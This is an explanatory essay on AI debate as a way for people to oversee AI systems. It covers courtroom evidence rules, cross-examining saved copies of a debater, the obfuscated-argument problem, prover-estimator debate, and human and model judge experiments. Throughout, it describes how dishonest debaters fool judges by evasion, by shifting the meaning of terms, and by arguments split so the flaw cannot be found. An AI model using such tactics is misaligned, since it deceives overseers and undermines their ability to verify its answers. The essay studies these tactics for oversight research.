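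The instructions Irving and colleagues suggested for judges partly prevent this. A judge looking for "the most useful true thing" could decide that the correct flight time isn't very useful. But the rule against misleading points applies even if the debate then fails to answer the original question, so a judge who mistook Alice's slip for deception might punish her for it. Irving and colleagues recognised that the debaters' behaviour would depend heavily on how much weight judges gave to better arguments relative to exposed flaws.

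Honest debaters could be especially vulnerable if the truth takes longer to explain. *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* argues that an honest debater who needs an economics textbook to make a case gives the opponent a whole textbook to nit-pick. Suppose each claim has an independent 1% chance of containing a small error. A case with ten claims has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a case with 100 claims has about a 63% chance. A judge who only asks whether each side has made a mistake would treat a small error in a long honest case the same as a serious error in a short false one.

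Alice could protect herself by leaving out the flight time or saying only that the journey takes most of a day. This would often be an improvement, since it discourages careless precision. But Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters exploited vague wording, changing what they meant whenever someone challenged them. A rule that punishes every small error could encourage the same vagueness in honest debaters.

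### Conceding small errors

Barnes and colleagues' rules offer a better defence. Each debater supports a position with two to four short claims, and the other debater can object to any of them. The first debater then concedes or challenges each objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument, so Alice can accept the correction about the flight and still recommend Alaska. If she challenges it, it can become the subject of the next round, and the winner of that round wins the whole debate. She therefore has good reason to concede an objection about one hour of flying time.

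This makes attacks on trivial errors much less effective, though it may not remove the incentive to try them. Barnes and colleagues pointed out that a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning benefits from any objection that is more than 10% likely to succeed. They were also unsure how much a judge should infer from a concession. Their judges had to assume that one debater was perfectly honest, and a debater was supposed to lose if there was compelling evidence that they had been misleading, so even a conceded mistake could look suspicious.

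The judge still has to decide which errors matter. A commenter on Barnes and colleagues' account predicted that a debater caught in a lie would start arguing that the point was irrelevant, but an honest debater would say the same about a trivial mistake. A reasonable test is to correct the error and check whether the answer still follows. The one-flaw rule works well for mathematical proofs, where correcting one false step may leave the conclusion without support. It is less suitable for conclusions that rest on several separate considerations.

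Suppose three considerations worth 5, 4 and 3 points favour Alaska, and one worth 6 points favours Bali. Alaska leads by 12 to 6. If Bob completely refutes the 5-point consideration, Alaska still leads by 7 to 6. Alice's answer would remain correct if he refuted any one of her considerations, but she would lose under a strict one-flaw rule. Irving and colleagues suggested that a debater could instead summarise how the evidence adds up and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. They thought this would work perfectly when the considerations combine by addition, but were unsure whether it would work in general. Even with addition, the judge must check whether an error changes the total.

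Punishing debaters for confusing or distracting the judge could discourage useful criticism. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* considers a debater who has found a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Mentioning it would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points but also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Suppose the debate is otherwise even and the 5-point gain applies only if the judge isn't confused. If confusion counts as a draw worth half a win, mentioning the flaw raises the debater's expected score from 50% to 54.5%. If confusion makes both debaters lose, the expected score falls to 49.5%, so the debater does better by keeping quiet.

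Graded scores might reduce nit-picking without this problem. Irving and colleagues compared a losing debater to a Go player who starts a risky fight because a heavy defeat is no worse than a narrow one. Attacking a trivial error can be a similar gamble. They suggested that the judge could give Alice a score between −1 and 1 and Bob the opposite score, which keeps the game zero-sum. Correcting the flight time might then raise Bob's score slightly without winning him the debate. But the judge would have to measure how much each error mattered, and Irving and colleagues said it was unclear how to ask people for such scores.

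## Did courtroom rules help when researchers borrowed them?

Tournament rules mostly govern how judges decide a round, while courts also control what the fact-finder hears. In a forum post comparing AI debate with evidence law, Cullen O'Keefe suggested that designers of AI debate could control what the judge hears too. Courts have long experience of people arguing before human fact-finders with prison or millions of dollars at stake, so he thought their rules would show which kinds of argument tend to mislead.

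### What evidence law keeps out

Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, relevant evidence is admissible unless another rule or law excludes it (Rule 402). The bar for relevance is low, since evidence only has to make a fact that matters to the case any more or less probable (Rule 401). Rule 403 lets the trial judge exclude relevant evidence when the danger of prejudicing, misleading or confusing the jury, or of wasting time, substantially outweighs its value as proof.

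Other rules restrict particular kinds of evidence. Lawyers generally can't use someone's violent character to argue that they acted violently on a particular occasion. The rules also limit hearsay, which is the use of a statement made outside court to prove that what it says is true. They also limit the use of past convictions or religious beliefs to attack a witness's honesty.

A perfect reasoner would not need most of these limits. Suppose a juror thinks guilt and innocence equally likely, then learns that the defendant has an old conviction. If guilty defendants are 1.5 times as likely as innocent ones to have such a conviction, the juror should raise their estimate of guilt from 50% to 60%. A juror who reacts as though guilty defendants were ten times as likely to have one would raise it to about 91%. Excluding the conviction would leave the estimate at 50%, which is much closer to the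 correct 60%.

O'Keefe suggested two ways to use courtroom rules in AI debate but tested neither. Developers could train AI debaters not to make certain kinds of argument, or a mediator could remove those arguments before the judge saw them.

O'Keefe answered the commenter who doubted that the rules had developed towards finding the truth. He said that truth is their stated goal and that their content mostly fits it. The test for relevance is very easy to pass, and most of the exceptions make sense as corrections for people's mistakes in weighing evidence. He thought the legal system pursued its other goals mainly through other rules, such as time limits on bringing a case. He conceded that a few evidence rules serve other goals, including the privilege that keeps lawyer-client conversations secret, but said courts interpret these narrowly.

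Even the ban on character evidence may have a purpose other than accuracy. Sklansky (2013), in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, considers the possibility that it keeps trials focused on evidence that people can avoid creating by not committing crimes. A rule with that purpose would be useful to a court even if it didn't make verdicts more accurate.

Even when courts aim at the truth, they rarely discover which of their verdicts were wrong, so they have had little feedback on which rules for excluding evidence help. Those rules are better treated as guesses about what misleads a judge or jury than as findings. Some would also transfer badly to AI debate. Two copies of one AI model have the same past, so a ban on attacking an opponent's record would do little, and a strict hearsay rule could stop a debater from quoting a textbook because the judge can't question its author.

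### Removing an argument or telling the judge to ignore it

A trial judge who excludes evidence before the jury hears it does roughly what O'Keefe's mediator would do. If the jury has already heard it, the judge can only tell jurors to disregard it. Designers of AI debate could give their judges similar instructions. This would take fewer resources than screening every statement, but research on mock jurors suggests it would also be less reliable.

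*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts towards the side it favoured, and telling jurors to ignore it did not eliminate the effect. According to *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence*, a summary published by the US Office of Justice Programs, the instruction may even reinforce the bias, though some jurors try so hard to be fair that they lean towards the defendant instead.

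Sklansky disputes the common view that these instructions are useless. In the 33 published experiments he lists, some instructions worked, some had no effect and some backfired. He also criticises how several experiments measured success. These invented conviction rates illustrate his point.

| What mock jurors heard | Share who would convict |
|---|---|
| No inadmissible evidence | 40% |
| Inadmissible evidence, with an instruction to ignore it | 48% |
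| Inadmissible evidence, with no instruction | 60% |

Comparing the last two groups shows that the instruction removed more than half of the effect. A researcher who compared only the first two would conclude that it failed, because jurors still convicted more often than if they had never heard the evidence. Some of the experiments on Sklansky's list made only this comparison, which can show whether an instruction works perfectly but not whether it works at all. His conclusion that instructions work imperfectly is therefore compatible with Steblay and colleagues' finding that instructions don't eliminate the effect.

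In one experiment, an instruction to disregard police testimony seemed to work fully for jurors who deliberated together but only partly for those who decided alone. Sklansky suggests that jurors who have to reason aloud find it harder to use forbidden evidence, and that they remind each other to set it aside. A judge reading an AI debate transcript alone would have no such help. In another experiment, though, mock jurors followed an instruction to ignore a wiretap more consistently when told it was unreliable than when told it was illegally obtained. Designers of AI debate would ban arguments because they mislead, which is the kind of reason jurors seem readier to accept.

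Sklansky argues that it may be enough for a court if jurors rely much less on forbidden evidence. A large reduction may not be enough in AI training. Suppose a misleading argument raises a debater's chance of winning by ten percentage points, and an instruction to the judge removes 70% of that effect. The debater still gains three percentage points by using the argument, so training may make it more common. Removing the argument before the judge reads it eliminates the entire gain.

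Someone has to recognise an argument as misleading before removing it. To apply Rule 403, a trial judge must estimate how much the evidence proves, which takes some understanding of the case. In a debate about a subject that people can't follow, a human mediator may be no better than the debate's judge at spotting misleading arguments, and an AI mediator would need supervision. Narrow bans, for instance on threatening or flattering the judge, would be easier to enforce but would catch fewer misleading arguments.

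### How dishonest debaters avoided being caught

AI debate researchers have given cross-examination more practical attention than evidence law. Barnes and colleagues developed a version of it at OpenAI in 2019, while having people debate physics problems. They took questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a worse one. They wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

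The first debates were free exchanges of short messages, and they did not work reliably even when bright, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters were often evasive. For example, when an honest debater asked whether uneven density in an iceberg would change the answer, the opponent pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Judges struggled to track which objections each side had answered.

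Barnes and colleagues' rules about short claims and objections made evasion harder, but they exposed a problem with ambiguous language. A dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and pushes aside more water, so water spills out of the tub. The argument depends on changing what "the iceberg" means.

| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase make the water spill? |
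|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | Yes | No |
| The ice and the trapped air | No | Yes |

The ice does sink lower, but water fills the space that the trapped air had occupied, so the level in the tub stays the same. Neither meaning of "the iceberg" supports the whole argument. If the honest debater denied that displacement increased, the opponent could say that the term meant the ice alone. If the honest debater accepted the increase but denied that water would spill, the opponent could switch to the other meaning. The honest debater could try to explain the trick, but had only 250 characters per argument and a judge who did not know the physics.

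### Questioning a copy of the opponent

The solution was to let a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent. Developers can save an AI system as it was when it made a claim and restore that copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument has since come under attack, so it can't choose whichever meaning of its claim is easiest to defend.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask the copy whether "the iceberg" included the air. If it said yes, the honest debater could show that the displacement does not increase. If it said no, they could accept the increase and show that it would not make the water spill. If it refused to answer, they could show the refusal to the judge. The questioning happens outside the main debate, and the judge sees only the exchanges that a debater chooses to quote.

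The debater can also ask the same question several times, for example ten, each time without the copy remembering its earlier answers. Suppose it says "ice alone" with probability p and otherwise says "ice and air". If the answers are independent, the chance that ten attempts produce a contradiction is

1 − p¹⁰ − (1 − p)¹⁰.

With p = 0.8, this is about 89%. A copy that always gives the same answer avoids the contradiction but commits itself to one meaning.

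A court can't go back and question a witness as they were at an earlier time, let alone ask the same question ten times. A witness remembers earlier questions and can often see where a new one is leading. Lawyers can confront a witness with something they said before the trial, but only if someone asked the right question at the time. Barnes and colleagues credited a conversation with Chelsea Voss for the idea of cross-examination in AI debate, so little more than the name may come from the courtroom. The findings on cross-examination before mock juries are therefore weak evidence of whether it will work there.

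In theory, cross-examination helps a lot. With perfect players, it extends the problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in exponential time. There is much less evidence that it helps in practice. Barnes and colleagues said it seemed to help and looked promising in several examples, but by then they had stopped comparing debate statistically with other methods, because testing new rules internally was faster.

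The researchers also had to approximate cross-examination, since people can't be copied. In one version, a debater surprised by an answer could return to the earlier round, fix the opponent's answer there and replay the debate. This depended on good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back. The researchers also designed a version with teams of two, but had not tested it when they wrote about it. If a debater suspected the opponent of changing an answer to suit the situation, the opponent's partner would answer the same question after seeing only the earlier part of the debate. The suspicious debater's partner would then guess which of the two answers came from the opponent's partner, and a correct guess would win the debate. A commenter pointed out that even a blind guess would be right half the time, so any team with less than a 50% chance of persuading the judge would do better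 to make the accusation, whether or not it was true.

Cross-examination could also make training AI systems unstable. A debater's copies need to agree with each other, but the debater may want to be unpredictable to an opponent that is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are identical and teammates lose unless they choose the same move. Anything that helps teammates predict each other also helps their opponents predict them. The researchers thought such a game had no equilibrium, so training might never settle on a stable strategy.

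### When nobody can find the flaw

Cross-examination helps an honest debater who knows what is wrong with an argument. In one of the physics debates, Barnes played both sides of a question about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, it had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side had an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, and she couldn't find the mistake in it. Using cross-examination to clarify the argument would not have helped, because she still would not have known which step to attack.

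Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, called this the obfuscated argument problem and illustrated it with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that the number is not prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater who wants to claim that it is prime can choose some number X and argue:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
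2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X, other than itself.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without knowing something about the factors. A debater who could tell every time could factor the number. So the honest debater guesses. The dishonest debater then divides the chosen range in two, and the honest debater has to guess again.

Suppose the debaters divide an argument in two ten times, and only one of the 1,024 possible endpoints is false. An honest debater who has to guess at each division has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false one, and would need about 710 such debates for an even chance of catching the lie at least once. In the example of counting primes below 2^20, by contrast, the honest debater could work out which half contained the error.

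Barnes and Christiano gave a general recipe for the trick in formal logic, without cryptography. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these must be false. If A is true, the false one is "A implies F", because a true statement can't imply a false one; otherwise it is "A". The debater can split each assertion in a similar way, and however many statements this produces, exactly one of them is false.

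Barnes and Christiano did not expect the RSA-2048 argument itself to defeat AI debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than checking the proof of the primality test, so failing to find a flaw means less when the task is factoring. But as far as they could tell, dishonest debaters could build similar arguments that were hard to distinguish from honest ones for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments could also be long, and every step had to be right. For some honest arguments, the judge had to be at least 99% confident about individual steps to favour the honest side, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

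The judge faces a difficult choice when a debater can't identify the flaw in an opponent's argument. If the argument stands, obfuscated falsehoods can win. If the debater only has to say that there must be a flaw somewhere, a dishonest debater can defeat any long, correct argument the same way. The problem may depend on the subject, since it was not significant in Michael and colleagues' debates. Barnes and Christiano had no solution and suggested that debate might be limited to arguments small enough to search for flaws or robust enough to survive a few.

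### Making the debater prove the estimate wrong

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) offered a theoretical answer. The prover breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the estimator only has to say how likely each combination of true and false claims is, not find the flaw in them. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

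Suppose the prover makes ten claims, exactly one of them is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and still reject the argument as a whole, because it is certain that one claim is false. The prover has to choose a claim where this estimate is badly wrong, but a randomly chosen claim is probably true, so 90% is close to right. The prover's reward is proportional to the estimator's error, and it earns that reward only if it correctly says whether the estimate is too high or too low, so the obfuscation gains it little.

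In the protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the estimator wins if neither side can find a flaw. This resembles putting a burden of proof on the prover, although they derived the protocol from complexity theory.

The guarantee for honest provers depends on two assumptions. The honest prover must be able to answer every smaller claim in its argument correctly, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't overturn its conclusion. Formally, an argument has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε,

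P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε.

A smaller ρ means a sturdier argument. Suppose a debater claims that most studies support a drug, and eight out of twelve do. Overturning the claim requires reversing two of those eight results. If the two are picked at random, each of the eight has a 1/4 chance of being reversed, but the claim is always overturned, so ρ is 1 ÷ 1/4 = 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100, because making one random step wrong gives each step a 1/100 chance of error but always breaks the proof.

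Brown-Cohen and colleagues expected many legal arguments, and conclusions drawn from many experiments, to be stable. For example, a prosecution may survive losing one of its witnesses. Long mathematical proofs are not stable, and the researchers suggested that software could check those separately. If the only available argument is unstable, the estimator can defeat it even when it is correct. The protocol would then miss a true answer without rewarding a false one.

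The main theorem compares what honest and dishonest provers can expect to earn. In a debate with d levels of smaller claims, an honest prover whose argument meets both assumptions can expect at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on nearly all questions. A prover that is right only a fraction c of the time can expect, on average over the questions, at most

c/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. Honesty therefore pays better once η is small enough.

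The gap can still be hard to learn from. With ρ = 4 and five levels, training would need on the order of 4⁵, or about 1,000, debates to get a useful signal, compared with about 100,000 if the opponent picked one of ten claims at random at each level. That advantage would disappear at ρ = 10. The theorem also allows the estimator at least eight times as much computation for each extra claim per round, so the prover can make only a few claims at a time.

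Another limitation is that the proof shows a good estimator exists, but not that training would find one. The proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting its estimates against the true answers, which developers would not have. An earlier version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error and later joined as co-authors. The corrected version dates from July 2026.

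### An attempt to train language models

In *When Debate Fails*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models on prover-estimator debate. They used multiple-choice questions about long passages. Small Llama models served as prover and estimator, and larger commercial models replaced the human judge.

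For each claim, they trained the estimator to minimise the squared error

(y − p)²,

where p is its estimated probability and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Always answering 50% would give an error of 0.25. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning, with rewards for finding claims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers.

Neither model learned reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its errors fluctuated without a clear downward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far it had moved from its original behaviour barely changed. Guan and Hou got similar results with models of three and eight billion parameters instead of one billion. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator rated nearly all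 of them close to 50%.

Guan and Hou blamed a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn from gradient-based training, and argued that the failure was not just a matter of scale. Their experiment can't establish that. If the prover barely changed, it never learned to play the game, and a model that can't break a claim into relevant parts can't be used to test a theorem about good players. They acknowledged that their models were small, that their debates were shallow, and that they had not tested obfuscated arguments directly. They also gave the estimator more help than the theory allows by training it on correct labels for the intermediate claims. In the original protocol, the judge checks only the last claim. The failure does show that training may not reach a good equilibrium even when one exists in theory.

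### Rules that researchers have tried and rules they have only proposed

The proposals are at very different stages.

| Rule | What happens in court | Progress in AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove misleading arguments before the judge sees them | Trial judges exclude evidence | Proposed |
| Tell the judge to ignore misleading arguments | Instructions have mixed results with mock jurors | A possible alternative to removing them |
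| Question a saved copy of the opponent | Impossible | Tried in approximate form with human debaters |
| Make a prover challenge an estimator's probabilities | No close equivalent | Proved to work under stated assumptions; small models did not learn it |

In debates between people, researchers have also tried verified quotations, which resemble courts' requirement that documents be authentic. But the rules that come most directly from evidence law have been tested least in AI debate, so there is no evidence yet that borrowing them helps.

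Testing courtroom rules properly would take many debates. If a rule raised judges' accuracy from 80% to 90%, researchers would need about 200 debates with the rule and 200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. That is expensive with human experts, which helps to explain why Barnes and colleagues preferred to look for obvious failures. AI debaters would be much cheaper, but people would still have to judge the results if researchers wanted to learn which arguments mislead people.

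## What happened when human debaters stood in for AI?

Irving and Askell proposed in 2019 that people play the part of the AI debaters. OpenAI's physics debates that year helped researchers refine the rules but did not settle whether debate makes judges more accurate. From 2022, researchers at New York University and elsewhere ran experiments that could test this. They used hard multiple-choice questions about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words, from a collection called QuALITY. These questions meet most of Irving and Askell's requirements for a good test if the debaters have read the story and the judge hasn't.

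### Written arguments that didn't help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced freelance writers as debaters. Each writer read a story and argued for one of two answers in up to 500 characters, adding one to three short extracts as evidence. Writers earned a bonus of 50 cents whenever a judge chose a wrong answer they had defended, and 10 cents for a right one, which gave them an incentive to make wrong answers convincing.

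The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds with the story, the extracts and the arguments. The same workers answered other questions with only the story and extracts, or only the story. They did best with the story and extracts but no arguments. In one group of about half the questions, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts added, and 71.7% with both the extracts and the arguments added.

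Of the 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 said they ignored the arguments, some after finding them too misleading. This resembles the scepticism of the mock jurors who discounted sound and flawed research alike. Ten extra words in an argument made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, although the arguments for right answers were no longer than those for wrong ones.

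The existing arguments contained no rebuttals because neither writer had seen the other's argument. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore hired freelance writers to rebut them. The judges were 16 freelancers, the better-performing half of a pilot group. They had up to five minutes for each judgement, could always look at the story and extracts, and could abstain.

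| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story and extracts only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| With arguments and replies | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. The researchers then changed the bonuses so that abstaining paid better unless judges were at least 75% sure. Judges who gave an answer under those terms were right about 83% of the time, with or without the arguments.

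The judges could consult the story, so any time they spent on the arguments was time they could have spent reading it. This seems a more likely explanation for the result than bad writing. When Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the arguments, the average was above 7 out of 10, and replies supporting the right answer scored slightly higher than replies supporting the wrong one. The exchange also stopped after one reply, so nobody had to defend that reply. Some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were arguable anyway.

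These experiments count against the simplest version of the proposal, in which a judge just reads a case for each side. They provide less evidence about longer debates in which the judge depends on the debaters.

### Debaters from a university team

Michael and colleagues ran that kind of debate in 2023. Twelve of their 19 participants were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, all with at least a year of competitive experience. The others were six of the researchers, three of whom had also debated competitively, and a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. Participants served as both debaters and judges.

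The judge never saw the story, only the debaters' arguments and the passages they chose to quote. Each turn could contain 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. At the end, the judge received a score of

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they had extended the debate. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would score −1. One who gave the right answer 90% after two extensions would score about −0.25. The formula rewards judges for reporting their real uncertainty and for not dragging out the debate.

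Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, and human debaters with GPT-4, an OpenAI model released that year. People judged every session.

| | Sessions | Judges' accuracy | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

With human debaters, debate beat consultancy by ten percentage points and took fewer rounds. The gap is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the test treats the sessions as independent even though the same 19 people produced them. The researchers also started the consultancies in June 2023, four months after the debates, and the mix of participants had changed by then. They ran partial checks for these problems, but the size of the advantage remains uncertain.

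The judges' mistakes show how an opponent helps. Human consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to draw out important evidence that the consultant was hiding. An opponent who had read the story could have quoted that evidence. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, and in 33% the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing their mind. The holiday example in the 2018 paper illustrates the same danger of stopping too early.

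Michael and colleagues dropped the rule that a debater loses once caught in a lie, because honest people misread stories and make mistakes. Judges usually ruled against a debater caught in an obvious lie anyway, which sometimes hurt the honest side. In 8% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it. These cases are few, but they support the worry that the strict rule would punish honest debaters for slips.

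The study can't show how much tournament training helped, because it had no comparison group of human debaters without that training. Its judges were also much better prepared than most jurors. They still varied in skill, and everyone in the top half was right in at least 90% of the human debates they judged. This fits Irving and Askell's hope of finding unusually good judges.

### Models take over the debating

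Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models for all the debaters and compared human judges with model judges. This is the experiment that BlueDot Impact cited. The questions came from the same collection, and the judges again could not see the stories.

In the main test, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument. A copy of the model that had not read the story then picked the version most likely to persuade a judge. Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument, and consultants had 300 words. The researchers recruited 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and how clearly they explained their decisions. These judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

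| | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The human figure for "no help" comes from a separate set of 24 questions. Debate again beat consultancy by ten points with human judges, this time with models as the debaters. Judges who could question the debaters during the debate were no more accurate than judges who only read the finished transcript. This is surprising because judges' questions had seemed to help in Irving and Askell's informal debates.

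### What a verified quotation proves

Judges in both experiments could rely on the quotations. Michael and colleagues' software highlighted any text that a debater had copied from the story. Khan and colleagues used a program that searched the story for each quotation, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It labelled exact matches verified and all other quotations unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only the verified ones.

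Without such a check, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would be unable to tell. Khan and colleagues tested how much this mattered, using GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. The judge was least accurate when debaters could only argue, more accurate when they could argue and quote, and most accurate when they could only quote. The debaters' arguments therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one, which is a concern because AI debate relies on argument to bring out the truth. The researchers still allowed arguments in their main experiments because people find them more natural to read.

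They did not repeat this test with human judges, but 81% of the 16 judges they surveyed said they relied mostly on the quotations. Parrish and colleagues had similarly found that extracts helped their crowdworkers but arguments didn't.

A genuine quotation can still mislead. In one of Parrish and colleagues' stories, an alien ship begs its human passengers not to hurt themselves, because its "masters will be displeased" if they arrive damaged. One writer quoted this to support the right answer, that the ship wanted to deliver the passengers to its masters unharmed. The other used the same quotation as evidence that the masters were bounty hunters. The honest reply was that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation can prove that something is missing from a text.

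An opponent can help by demanding a passage that mentions bounty hunters. If a capable debater who can read the whole story can't produce one, the judge has good reason to doubt that it exists. Khan and colleagues' instructions encouraged debaters to point out when the other side had no direct quotations, whereas a lone consultant would never volunteer that their own argument lacked them.

Khan and colleagues said their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. They suggested that debaters could use simulators in mathematics or experimental data in physics. But some of an advanced model's knowledge may not come from any source it can cite, and a quotation checker would be of little use in those cases.

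### Did skilled debaters mislead the judges?

If contests reward tactics, as critics say, judges should do worse as debaters become more skilled. Researchers have compared weaker and stronger debaters in several ways, always with one side defending the right answer and the other the wrong one.

| Comparison | Accuracy in debate | Accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4 to human debaters | Rose from 78% to 84% | Fell from 80% to 74% |
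| From less to more persuasive models, over several rounds | Rose | Fell |
| Models trained to argue for a single turn | Rose with skill | Rose with skill |

The first row comes from Michael and colleagues, and neither change in it is statistically significant. GPT-4 also differed from the human debaters in more than general skill. It quoted only about a third as much new text per round, and it was bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. Its training to be honest may have made it worse at arguing for wrong answers.

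Khan and colleagues ran a better test, using 20 debaters made from four language models. The debaters differed in how many drafts they wrote and whether they revised them after criticism. In a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo, each debater received one Elo rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. The gap between the two ratings was larger for more persuasive debaters. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions, and verdicts were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

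Their human judges were right 88% of the time, which corresponds to a truth advantage of about 350 Elo points, far more than the 50 points in the tournament example. About 70 of those 350 points come from the questions themselves, because people who guessed without help were right 60% of the time.

Lone consultants showed the opposite trend. As they became more persuasive, those defending wrong answers gained the most, and judges became less accurate. A skilled consultant can leave out a passage that would undermine their case, but in a debate a skilled opponent will find it. In 67% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, the honest debater chose quotations badly, so better debaters could have avoided many of the errors, although the dishonest side would improve too.

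Human judges also did worse when Khan and colleagues gave them debates between weaker models. This check used 519 judgements on a different set of questions, which may account for some of the drop. With model judges, the two weaker debaters were 139 Elo points apart, but human judges' results with the two were very similar. A model that is good at persuading other models may not be as good at persuading people.

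*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* complicates the finding about consultants. Judges became more accurate as the consultants' skill rose when models argued for one turn, but not when they argued for two. The one-turn experiment also included a "double consultancy", in which the judge reads separate cases from two consultants. With only one turn, this has the same format as a debate, since nobody can reply. Judges still reached more accurate verdicts with models trained to win debates than with models trained as consultants, which suggests that training against an opponent changed how the models argued even when they couldn't respond to one.

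Khan and colleagues found that the model judge favoured longer arguments, even when they were worse, so they set strict word limits. The finding that accuracy rose with debaters' skill therefore comes from debates in which this tactic was restricted. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became noticeably less accurate when debates went beyond two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy held steady. This is consistent with Irving and Askell's earlier suggestion that debate might help only judges above some threshold of ability.

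Overall, the critics' prediction failed in these experiments, but it could still come true for much stronger debaters. Choosing the best of 16 drafts is a weaker search for winning arguments than long training, and Michael and colleagues acknowledged that their human debaters may have missed strategies that would defeat an honest opponent.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges in Michael and colleagues' study began 91% of the debates nearly undecided, giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Jurors and voters often start with stronger views, as would many people judging debates between AI systems on public questions.

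In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this with 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. The debaters were two copies of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with relevant sources to cite. The 68 judges, half of them sceptical of mainstream views about the disease, came from an online pool of 650 people. They gave an opinion, took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy in which they could ask questions, and then gave their opinion again. Each format had 448 sessions.

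| | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |

Mainstream and sceptical judges both improved by about seven points after debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy, in which judges hear from a single adviser, was significant for mainstream judges but not for sceptical ones (p = 0.2), mainly because consultancy helped the sceptics and harmed the mainstream group. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49.3% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one.

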